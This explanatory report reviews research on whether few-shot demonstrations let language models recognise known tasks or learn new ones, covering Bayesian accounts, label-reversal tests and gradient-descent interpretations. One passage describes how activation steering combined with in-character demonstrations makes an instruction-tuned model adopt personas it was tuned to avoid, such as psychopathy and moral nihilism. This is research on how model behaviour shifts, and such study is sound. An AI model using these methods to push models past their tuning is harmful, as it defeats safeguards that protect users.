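# Task recognition and task learning: what few-shot demonstrations do to a language model

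## What demonstrations contain, and two explanations of why they help

In-context learning is when a language model performs a task better because of text in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The text is usually a few solved examples of the task followed by an unsolved one. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 did better on most tasks when its prompt contained more solved examples.

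One explanation for that finding, which researchers call task recognition, is that the demonstrations may let the model identify a task it had already learned from its training text, much as a title or an instruction would. The other, task learning, is that the model may work out from the demonstrations how inputs go with answers, using them as a very small set of training data.

### A film-review prompt

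Suppose someone gives a model these four lines:

```
A warm and funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
I wanted my two hours back. Sentiment: negative
The ending alone is worth the ticket. Sentiment: positive
The jokes fell flat and the plot made no sense. Sentiment:
```

The three reviews with their answers are demonstrations, and the unanswered review is the query. The words "positive" and "negative" are the label space, the set of answers the task allows. This prompt is "three-shot" because it has three demonstrations, and with none it would be "zero-shot". Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 could process at once.

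GPT-3 in its original form is a base model: its training consisted only of predicting the next token in a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining, and nobody had tuned it afterwards to follow instructions. To such a model the four lines are not a request. They are the beginning of a document, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come after the last colon. To turn those probabilities into an answer, experimenters commonly compare the allowed labels and take the most probable:

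$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Here $C$ is the label space, $x_1, y_1$ to $x_k, y_k$ are the demonstrated inputs with their labels, and $x$ is the query. The zero-shot answer comes from the same expression without the demonstrations, $P(y \mid x)$. The question is why adding demonstrations so often produces the right label when the zero-shot answer is wrong.

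Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer revises. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the revision at layer $l$ for the token in position $i$ as a sum:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{j} a_{i,j}^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The term $m$ is the output of a block that processes each position separately. Each $a$ is the output of an attention head, which takes a weighted mixture of the hidden states at the current and earlier positions and copies information from them to the current one. Information from the three demonstrations can therefore reach the last colon, where the model must produce its answer, only through attention heads. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at that colon into a score for each token in its vocabulary.

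The induction head, a well-studied type of attention head, finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. At the last colon of the film prompt, it finds the earlier colons and copies the labels "positive" and "negative". This supplies the two candidate answers but doesn't necessarily favour the right one.

### What the demonstrations carry

The three solved reviews contain several kinds of information. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) distinguished four kinds and devised a way to corrupt each one while changing the others as little as possible.

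The demonstrations show four things. The first is the kind of input to expect, here short, informal opinions about films. Min and colleagues removed this information by replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text. The second is the label space, which the researchers removed by substituting random English words for the labels. The third is the format, which they define narrowly as a label following each input; a list of reviews without labels, or of labels without reviews, lacks it. The fourth is the pairing of labels with reviews. Drawing each label at random from the label space destroys the pairing but keeps the format.

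These four are harder to separate in the film prompt. The word "positive" is part of the label space, but its meaning also lets anyone who sees it after a film review guess the task. The word "Sentiment" reveals the task even sooner, and it appears in the query as well as in the demonstrations. (Min and colleagues kept such wording out of most of their prompts and tested hand-written templates separately.) Only the pairing explicitly shows that praise goes with "positive" and complaint with "negative". A reader who knows English hardly needs to be shown that, and the dispute is about whether a base model does.

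### How the question arose

Although their title uses the word "learners", Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms were agnostic on whether the model learns new tasks at run time or recognises patterns from its training. In discussing the limitations of their work, they described a spectrum. At one end, the training text already contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from scratch. They thought that GPT-3's place on this spectrum might vary from task to task. It probably learns to unscramble words or use invented ones from scratch, they suggested, whereas translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining".

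Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued more firmly, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, that the main function of examples is "task location", which means directing the model to one of the many tasks it can already do. They reasoned that a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone the vocabulary and grammar of French, so a model that translates well after reading them must be using knowledge already in its weights. If so, a good prompt without examples should work as well.

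They tested this on French-to-English translation using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better). On a GPT-3 model that they believed had 13 billion weights, their reproduction of OpenAI's prompts scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer prompt that used only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. With one example, the plainer prompt's score fell to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

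The result shows that zero-shot scores can badly understate what a model can do, and that examples sometimes make up for a poor prompt. It does not show much about learning in general. Reynolds and McDonell tested only one task, because they lacked time and money, and Brown and colleagues had already placed that task near the recognition end. The 64-example score in the original GPT-3 paper, 38.3, was also higher than any score they obtained, though they could not rerun that condition. They did not claim that examples are useless. A task that calls for an unusual format may be easier to show than to describe.

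### Definitions and a formula

The terms in current use come from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition, in their definition, is a model's ability to recognise the mapping from inputs to labels by observing the demonstrated inputs and the demonstrated labels, without the information about which belongs to which. The model then applies what pretraining taught it about that mapping. When a model does this and nothing else,

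$$P\big(y \mid (x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k);\ x\big) = P\big(y \mid \{x_1, \ldots, x_k\}, \{y_1, \ldots, y_k\};\ x\big)$$

where $x$ is again the query and $k$ the number of demonstrations. On the left, the probability of an answer depends on the pairs. On the right, it depends on a collection of inputs and a separate collection of labels. Imagine cutting the film prompt into strips and putting the reviews in one pile and the labels in another. A model that only recognises tasks would give "negative" the same probability from the two piles as from the intact prompt. There are three ways to deal out two "positive" labels and one "negative" among three reviews, and all three would yield the same answer to the query.

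The equation is an idealisation. For example, it ignores the order of the demonstrations, but real models are sensitive to it. It also doesn't show whether the answer is right, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

Task learning is the ability to learn from the demonstrated pairs a mapping that the model did not learn in pretraining. Pan and colleagues give no equation for it, but it implies that the equality above must fail, because the answer now comes from the pairs. With correct demonstrations of a familiar task, both abilities can operate together and lead to the same answer, so good performance on an ordinary prompt is not evidence for one over the other.

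Researchers define recognition differently. Yang and colleagues use the term only for identifying the set of candidate labels. In the film query, this narrows the answer to "positive" or "negative", whereas recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense also includes answering the query from prior knowledge. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish skill recognition from skill learning. They define a skill as a "data generation function", an underlying rule for generating text. The model either selects a rule it acquired in pretraining (skill recognition) or acquires a new one from the prompt (skill learning). They consider Pan and colleagues' distinction narrower because it rests on how classification accuracy changes when experimenters alter labels, while a rule for generating text can cover other tasks and suits mathematical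 analysis.

The word "learning" is also ambiguous. Min and colleagues distinguish a strict sense, capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the demonstrations, from a broad one that includes adapting to the kind of input, the label space and the format. Task learning is learning in the strict sense, but a model that only recognises tasks still learns in the broad sense.

### Four ways to label the same reviews

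Correct demonstrations cannot separate the two abilities, so experimenters change the labels. The table applies the four usual conditions to the film prompt. Its last two columns follow from the definitions and describe two imaginary models, one that only recognises tasks and one that only learns from the pairs.

| Labels | The three demonstrated answers | Answer to the query from recognition alone | Answer to the query from learning alone |
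|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive, negative, positive | negative | negative |
| Random | for instance negative, negative, positive | negative | unreliable, since the pairs follow no rule |
| Reversed | negative, positive, negative | negative | positive |
| Abstract | for instance 1, 0, 1 | no basis for choosing between 0 and 1 | 0 |

Min and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both draw each random label from the label space with equal chances, so in a task with two labels about half of them are correct. Besides changing which label goes with which input, the draw can leave a label out of the prompt entirely. In a two-label task, this happens in one prompt in four with three demonstrations, and in about one in 33,000 with the 16 demonstrations that Min and colleagues normally used.

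Reversed labels are all wrong, but they still follow a consistent rule. That rule is the opposite of the one that pretraining suggests, so this is the only condition in which the two imaginary models give opposite answers.

Abstract labels remove the help that word meanings provide. Pan and colleagues used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and replaced wording such as "Sentiment" with neutral wording such as "Label". They found that a pretrained model tends to associate even "0" with "negative", so they reassigned the labels to classes for each prompt. An answer counted as correct if it matched the true class's label in that prompt.

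### What each explanation predicts

If demonstrations help by letting the model recognize a task it already knows, wrong answers in them should reduce accuracy only slightly, as long as those answers come from the task's set of labels. If the model instead learns the task from the demonstrations, accuracy should fall as the share of wrong answers grows, and reversing all the labels should make the model give reversed answers. Experiments have found signs of both, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations.

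Min and colleagues hypothesize that more demonstrations should also affect the two abilities differently. A few reviews are enough to show the kind of input, the labels and the format, so the benefit of recognition should level off early. The relation between inputs and labels is harder to extract, and each further pair adds evidence about it, so learning should keep improving. Varying the number of demonstrations is a weaker test than changing the labels, because recognition could also keep improving with more demonstrations. On the Bayesian account, which treats demonstrations as evidence about which known task is at hand, additional ones make the identification more certain. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) derive a result of this type in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, showing that for tasks represented in pretraining, more demonstrations make the model less sensitive to the wording of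 the prompt template.

The two explanations disagree most about new tasks. Task recognition cannot supply a mapping that the model does not already have, so Min and colleagues warned that in-context learning may fail on tasks whose correspondence between inputs and labels pretraining did not capture. Task learning does not have this limit. But it is hard to find a task that is certainly new because, as Tong and colleagues point out, a model may complete an unfamiliar task by doing familiar subtasks one at a time.

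Abstract labels raise a similar doubt. A model that answers "0" to the film query may have learned to classify reviews from three examples. Or it may have recognised sentiment classification from the reviews themselves and learned from the pairs only that 0 means "negative" rather than "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the demonstrated pattern back onto concepts from pretraining, in which case what they measure as task learning could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

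## Recognition: demonstrations as evidence about a known task

Nobody trains a base model to learn from worked examples, so an explanation of few-shot prompting has to show how next-token prediction could produce the ability. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) derive it from the fact that a document tends to keep to one subject and one form. A short Wikipedia biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts the next sentence better if it has used the earlier ones to narrow down what kind of text this is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that holds a document together its latent concept. They propose that a model makes the same inference from a few-shot prompt, and that demonstrations help because they are evidence about the concept.

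Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The two solved lines can only have indicated that a nationality should come next, rather than an occupation or a date, because they contain no information about Marie Curie.

### Prediction as a weighted average

Xie and colleagues analyse idealised text in which each document is generated in two steps. The first step draws a latent concept $\theta$ at random from a prior distribution. The second generates the tokens with a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of unobserved states and emits a token at each step. The concept fixes the probability of moving from one state to another. Under the biography concept, a state that emits names would often lead to one that emits nationalities.

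The best possible predictor of such text does not know the concept, so it averages over all of them:

$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt}) \; P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

The second factor is the posterior, the weight each concept has after the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior multiplied by the probability that the concept would generate this prompt. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior may concentrate almost entirely on one concept, and the average then nearly equals that concept's own prediction. The model has in effect selected a task, though it need not list the concepts or compute the sum explicitly.

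A few-shot prompt does not look like a pretraining document, which makes this inference harder. In a biography, "German" is followed by "physicist", but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which is improbable even under the right concept. Each join between two demonstrations adds another improbable transition, and a wrong concept might happen to make these transitions more probable than the right one does. The paper's main theorem shows when the inference still works despite them.

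Take a prompt with $n$ demonstrations of $k$ tokens each, the last token being the answer. To compare the right concept $\theta^*$ with a rival $\theta$, Xie and colleagues use the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

The prompt multiplies the rival's odds against the right concept by $e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, this factor shrinks exponentially with each new demonstration. It does so whenever

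$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side of the inequality is the signal inside one demonstration. $\mathrm{KL}_j$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the rival's prediction for the $j$-th token is from the true distribution. The terms on the right bound the error from the unnatural beginning of each demonstration and from the separator before it. If the inequality holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible answer as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

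The sum covers all the tokens in a demonstration, so both the input and the label provide evidence, and longer demonstrations provide more. In the film prompt, the words "a superb cast" help identify the task whatever label follows them. Some rival concepts may be too similar to the right one to satisfy the inequality, but they also make similar predictions. In that case, Xie and colleagues bound the extra error by a quantity that falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

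The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly and that the right concept is one of those that generated the pretraining text. The second assumption restricts the result to recognition, since the proof does not cover tasks outside that family of concepts. Real text is also not a mixture of hidden Markov models. The philosophical paper *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is therefore not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

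### The GINC experiments

To test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning). It has 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens, generated from five equally likely concepts, each a hidden Markov model with its own transition probabilities. The researchers trained small transformers (the architecture of the GPT models) and LSTMs (an older recurrent design) to predict the next token, then prompted the trained models with up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory implies.

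The ability disappeared under three changes. When all the pretraining text came from a single concept, the model did not need to infer which concept applied, and extra demonstrations made no difference. When the text was generated with random transitions, the model saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, but no concept ran through each document, and demonstrations again did not help. A transformer pretrained on the usual five concepts also failed on prompts generated from five new ones.

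That last failure is the clearest available example of recognition without learning, because the researchers knew that the concepts were new to the model. But the model was pretrained on only five concepts, and a model pretrained on a more diverse set of tasks may behave differently on new ones.

The paper also reports an effect of scale. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out text equally well (both had a loss of 1.33), but the larger one got 85% of the in-context answers right and the smaller one 81%. Xie and colleagues suggest that size may improve in-context learning in some way other than by fitting the text better. The evidence is thin, because the 95% intervals of the two accuracies overlap and both models scored about 98% with a vocabulary of 150. An LSTM with 28 million weights also beat the 16-layer transformer, which had 115 million,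 by 96% to 85%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's design suits hidden Markov models.

GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. Rearranging the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In one variant, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, a few demonstrations gave worse results than none, though accuracy could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues guess that the unnatural joins between demonstrations distract the model at first. Something similar may explain Reynolds and McDonell's translation result, where a single example lowered the score of a prompt that worked well without any.

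### How wrong answers can identify a task

The Bayesian account makes a less obvious prediction about wrong labels, illustrated below by a worked example with invented numbers.

Let two concepts compete to explain a set of labelled film reviews. One is ordinary sentiment labelling. The other is reversed sentiment labelling, which attaches "negative" to praise and "positive" to complaint. Ordinary labelling is far more common in text, so let it start ahead by 1000 to 1. Text also contains mistakes and irony, so let a label fit its task with probability 0.95 and contradict it with probability 0.05. A correctly labelled review then multiplies the odds in favour of ordinary labelling by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a wrongly labelled one divides them by 19. After $r$ right and $w$ wrong labels,

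$$\frac{P(\text{ordinary} \mid \text{demonstrations})}{P(\text{reversed} \mid \text{demonstrations})} = 1000 \times 19^{\,r-w}$$

Two right and two wrong labels cancel, and the odds return to 1000 to 1. A model that reasoned this way would answer the query as if the wrong labels were not there. Three demonstrations that are all reversed divide the odds by 6,859, so the odds favour reversed labelling by about 7 to 1 and the model would give the opposite answer.

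The number of reversed examples needed to overturn the prior depends heavily on how reliable the labels are under each concept. If a label fits its task with probability 0.7 instead of 0.95, each demonstration shifts the odds by a factor of only 7/3, and overturning the same prior takes nine.

Wrong labels can still identify the task, as long as they come from its label space. Suppose we add a topic-labelling task, where the label names a film's subject, such as "war" or "romance", and the word "negative" has a probability of 0.001. The prompt then shows a positive review labelled "negative". Under sentiment labelling, this mistake has a probability of 0.05, so the wrong label favours sentiment labelling over topic labelling by 50 to 1. Three such labels favour it by 125,000 to 1.

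Random labels do not always cancel out, though. Among 16 labels drawn at random, ten or more are wrong in about 23% of prompts, which is enough to overturn a prior of 1000 to 1 if label reliability is 0.95. If reliability is 0.7, overturning that prior takes at least thirteen wrong labels, which happens in about 1% of prompts. So if a real model keeps its accuracy on nearly all randomly labelled prompts, the account must assume either a prior stronger than 1000 to 1 or a low label reliability.

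By the same arithmetic, reversed answers after reversed demonstrations do not by themselves refute the Bayesian account. A model that only recognises tasks in Pan and colleagues' sense never reverses its answers, but the Bayesian account allows reversal. It treats the pairing as further evidence about which known task is at hand, and reversed labelling may itself be a known task, though a rare one. Sarcasm, games of opposites and badly labelled datasets all occur in text. A model that gives reversed answers after enough reversed demonstrations has certainly used the pairs, but it may have used them to identify a task it had already learned in pretraining.

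### Concepts in real models, and concepts made of parts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, dropped the hidden Markov assumption and looked for the latent concept in models trained on real text. They took $\theta$ to be a task together with its format. To approximate it, they added ten new tokens per task to the vocabulary of GPT2-large, a small GPT model. They trained only the numbers representing those tokens, so that the model predicted the right answers when the tokens were in the prompt. Then, for each of 100 candidate demonstrations, they measured the probability the model assigned to the concept tokens after the demonstration, and kept the four candidates with the highest values. On the Bayesian account, these demonstrations give the strongest evidence for the task.

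The selected demonstrations improved accuracy by 12.5% relative to randomly chosen ones, averaged over eight classification datasets and eight GPT models, the largest of which had 175 billion weights. Selecting with random tokens from the ordinary vocabulary did not improve accuracy. A small model could pick examples that suited much larger ones, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to similar pretraining text. The finding does not exclude learning, however, because the selected examples would also make good training data. In a film-review dataset, they were longer and more complex than the rest, sometimes with a "but" in the middle, and across datasets their labels were usually balanced.

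Neither of these accounts explains new tasks, yet language models handle many prompts that probably have no close precedent. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replace the fixed list of concepts with a grammar. In their model, text is generated by combining reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating one operation over a series of objects. A prompt that lists countries with their capitals therefore repeats a known operation, even if no pretraining document had that form.

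Other explanations of the same prompt are possible. It could be a chance string of words, or it could alternate between capitals and largest cities. These need longer descriptions, and in Hahn and Goyal's grammar the guaranteed minimum probability of a structure falls exponentially with its description length. An ideal predictor therefore favours the simplest structure that fits. They prove that, over prompts with a growing number of examples up to $n$, its expected total number of errors is at most of the order of

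$$R_n + D$$

where $D$ is the description length of the task and $R_n$ measures how much complexity it adds to repeat an operation $n$ times. Each error gives the predictor some information about the task, so a task with a short description cannot cause many of them. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error rate goes to zero. Hahn and Goyal also trained small transformers on text from such a grammar, and these could combine skills that had never occurred together in training.

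In this scheme, reversed sentiment labelling is sentiment labelling followed by a swap. The extra step makes it less probable at the outset, and the odds of 1000 to 1 in the worked example can be read as how much less probable. But the scheme weakens the contrast between the two explanations. If the model has enough parts to combine, almost any mapping is a combination of known parts, and finding the right combination from a few pairs looks much like learning. Mao and colleagues accordingly list Hahn and Goyal's theory under both skill recognition and skill learning.

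### Do real models update like a Bayesian?

Theory and small synthetic models show that recognition could work this way, but Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that large models do not actually follow Bayes' rule.

Their test is easiest to follow in a clinical trial. Suppose a trial has 100 patients, and a model sees the outcomes of the first 50. It can predict the next patient's outcome directly. Or it can invent outcomes for several more patients, add them to its own prompt, and only then make a prediction. The invented patients contain no new information, so over many repetitions the second kind of prediction should on average equal the first. In symbols, with $Z_i$ for the $i$-th outcome and $z_{1:n}$ for the outcomes seen so far,

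$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

for every $k$. This is the martingale property. Any Bayesian predictor that treats the order of the data as irrelevant must have it. A model that lacks it changes its opinion by consulting itself, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

They tested Llama 2 and Mistral (each with 7 billion weights), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in only some experiments, GPT-4 on three kinds of synthetic data. The simplest was a series of zeros and ones, like flips of a biased coin. After observing 50 flips, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model when they generated 25 more, but models left that range more often when they generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the setting that the paper reports first, and GPT-3.5 deviated from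 the reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated in a small diagnostic task written out in words. They also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as data accumulate. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came close to that rate. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

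Falck and colleagues have falsified a strict version of the Bayesian account. Their data are small and synthetic, as they acknowledge, and a model has many chances to err in a long generated sequence. On the coin flips, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible, in which case the result counts for less against base models. The test also requires the martingale property, which Xie and colleagues' claim does not imply. Order matters in text generated by a hidden Markov model, so an exact Bayesian predictor of such text need not have that property. The results show that the models do not treat data as independent draws from one unknown source, but a model could fail in that respect and still infer the task from the demonstrations.

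In other experiments, models came closer to the Bayesian ideal. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) also used biased coins and found that models often start from a skewed prior but then broadly update as Bayes' rule prescribes. Most of the deviation from the ideal came from the prior. The flips in the prompt also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

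In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) address the related complaint that the order of the examples changes a model's predictions when it should not. They trace the effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position, and measure how much it reduces predictive accuracy. By that measure, the model's predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a statistician who simply extrapolates the observed frequencies, and the difference was largest when there were few examples. This approach is reasonable, but it cannot settle the matter either. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cautions that good average predictions do not by themselves show that a predictor is Bayesian.

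### Predicting when behaviour switches

Whether demonstrations add up like evidence weighed against a prior matters more to the dispute over recognition than whether models follow Bayes' rule exactly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this by varying the evidence and the prior separately. They varied the evidence by changing the number of demonstrations, and the prior by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden state to push its output towards some concept. To make the vector, they averaged the hidden states for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other.

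If steering shifts the prior and demonstrations supply evidence, their effects should add up on the scale of log odds:

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid \text{prompt})}{P(c' \mid \text{prompt})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the target concept and $c'$ its absence, $m$ is the steering strength, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The constant $b$ is the prior log odds, $\gamma$ the weight of the evidence, and $a$ the effect of steering. When $\alpha$ is above zero, each further demonstration counts for less than the one before. Converted to a probability, the formula gives an S-shaped curve, so behaviour hardly changes at first, switches over a short range of $N$, and then levels off. The switch happens after fewer demonstrations when the model is steered towards the concept, and after more when it is steered away.

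The main experiments used five personas that a tuned model would normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and a belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, a dataset supplied 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say them. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 example answers in character and steered it at a range of strengths. They fitted the formula's four constants on some strengths, and its predictions for the others had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted the number of demonstrations at which the model adopted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. The overall fit was about as good for two other models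 of similar size and for a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

They also tried a version of reversed labels in which the model read sentences from financial news and the demonstrations permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The formula again fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona. On the Bayesian account, the prior odds against permuted labels may be longer, or each demonstration may carry less weight. Either would be unsurprising, since characters with unpleasant views are common in the pretraining text and permuted sentiment labels are rare.

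A good fit is weaker evidence for recognition than the correlations suggest. Many processes produce an S-shaped curve, including gradual learning, and a formula with four adjustable constants can fit a wide range of such curves. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the prior from the behaviour rather than measuring it independently. They gave later demonstrations less weight based on earlier observations of language models, whereas a simple Bayesian model that treated the examples as independent would weight them equally. They fitted averages rather than individual answers, considered only two competing concepts at a time, and used models tuned to follow instructions. The additivity is stronger evidence because it relates a change inside the network to a change in the prompt, and one set of constants per dataset fits both. However, very strong steering broke the pattern, and the answers fell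 back to chance.

### Can a model state the task it has recognised?

If demonstrations lead a model to select a task, we might expect it to be able to generate a correct description of that task. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, investigated this with artificial rules that they knew in full. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high. A rule used at most four of these attributes, and could require all of several conditions, any one of them, or at least a certain number of them. The researchers checked that only one rule could have produced the labels, then gave 100 or 200 labelled examples of it to four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion weights.

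The models classified new inputs correctly 67 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers mechanically applied the rules that the models wrote down, accuracy was only 50 to 63%. None of the models ever named exactly the right set of relevant attributes. They listed 6.6 to 7.5 on average, which was nearly all of them. They also tended to allow too many levels for each attribute and require too many conditions. The written rules gave the wrong answer on about a third of the test inputs that the models had classified correctly.

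Liu and colleagues next supplied parts of the answer. When told the relevant attributes, models could often recover the rules that required several conditions at once, but none of the others. Naming the attributes and their permitted levels was enough for most models, although for rules that required a certain number of conditions, they sometimes had to be given that number as well. However, adding one plausible but unnecessary level to each attribute reduced recovery of the rule in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type.

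These results fit Bayesian averaging better than the idea that a model finds the right task and then performs it, because averaging doesn't require choosing a single concept. A posterior spread over many similar rules can predict most labels correctly even if none of them is the true rule. Stating a rule may also be a separate skill. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to write rules, it recovered 96% of the rules of one type, but its direct predictions fell to chance. Training on both skills together brought both above 95%.

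The rules themselves are harder to explain as recognition. They are arbitrary combinations of attributes and levels, so pretraining is unlikely to have contained each of them as a ready-made task. Prior knowledge offers little reason to choose one label over the other, so the models' advantage over guessing must come largely from the pairs. Recognition can explain this only in Hahn and Goyal's extended sense, in which the rule is a new combination of familiar parts.

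## Learning: demonstrations as training data read at run time

Researchers who favour the learning explanation compare the pairs in a prompt to the training set of an ordinary machine-learning method. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes the model as taking in a dataset and returning predictions for new inputs, as a statistician's line-fitting procedure does. The model acquired its procedure by training on many prompts rather than being programmed with it. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model applies the procedure to whatever pairs the next prompt contains.

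A model could learn without changing its weights if they held a way of learning rather than the answer to any one task. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, propose that the hidden states contain a small temporary model, which the network fits to the demonstrations as it processes them. Such a network could handle tasks that were not in its training data, including arbitrary rules like those that Liu and colleagues tested. The clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the network was trained on.

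### Fitting a new function from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch on prompts that contained only numbers, no text. For each prompt they drew a random vector $w$ of 20 numbers and a series of random inputs $x_i$ of the same length. They computed each answer as $y_i = w^\top x_i$, multiplying each number in the input by the matching number in $w$ and adding the results. The transformer had to predict each answer from its input and the input-answer pairs before it. Each of the 32 million training prompts had a new $w$, so the transformer could do well only by working out the function from those pairs.

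Twenty examples are enough to determine the 20 unknown numbers in $w$, so from then on least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions, makes no errors. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a network that stored every $w$ from training and used the best one would have had an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different vectors. It did about as well on new vectors, although using the best of the 10,000 would have given an error of about 0.5.

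The procedure also worked on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, all the demonstrated inputs shared one pattern of plus and minus signs, and the query almost always had a different pattern. The error with 40 examples was only 0.004, so the network was not just copying the answer of the most similar example. Tripling the size of the inputs, however, raised the error to 0.58.

Other networks learned to fit other families of functions. One trained on random decision trees had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, the only part of the inputs these trees used. Another network fitted small neural networks about as well as conventional training did on the same 100 examples.

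Each function in these tests was new to the network, which meets the definition of task learning, although the network had already been trained on the same family of functions millions of times. Garg and colleagues showed that a transformer can implement a learning procedure, but they left open how far large language models do so.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out what such a procedure could look like inside a network. Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks. It measures the error on the training data and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. For a linear model that predicts $W_0 x$, one step on the average squared error of $N$ data points changes the weights by

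$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

An attention head can do the same arithmetic. Each demonstration supplies two vectors, a key and a value, and the token that the head is updating supplies a third, here called the search vector. (Its usual name is "query", which in this report means the unsolved input.) The head multiplies each key by the search vector to get a number, weights the values by those numbers and adds them up. Standard attention first passes the numbers through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left the softmax out, which gives linear attention:

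$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j)$$

They put each demonstration into a single token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and chose the matrices by hand:

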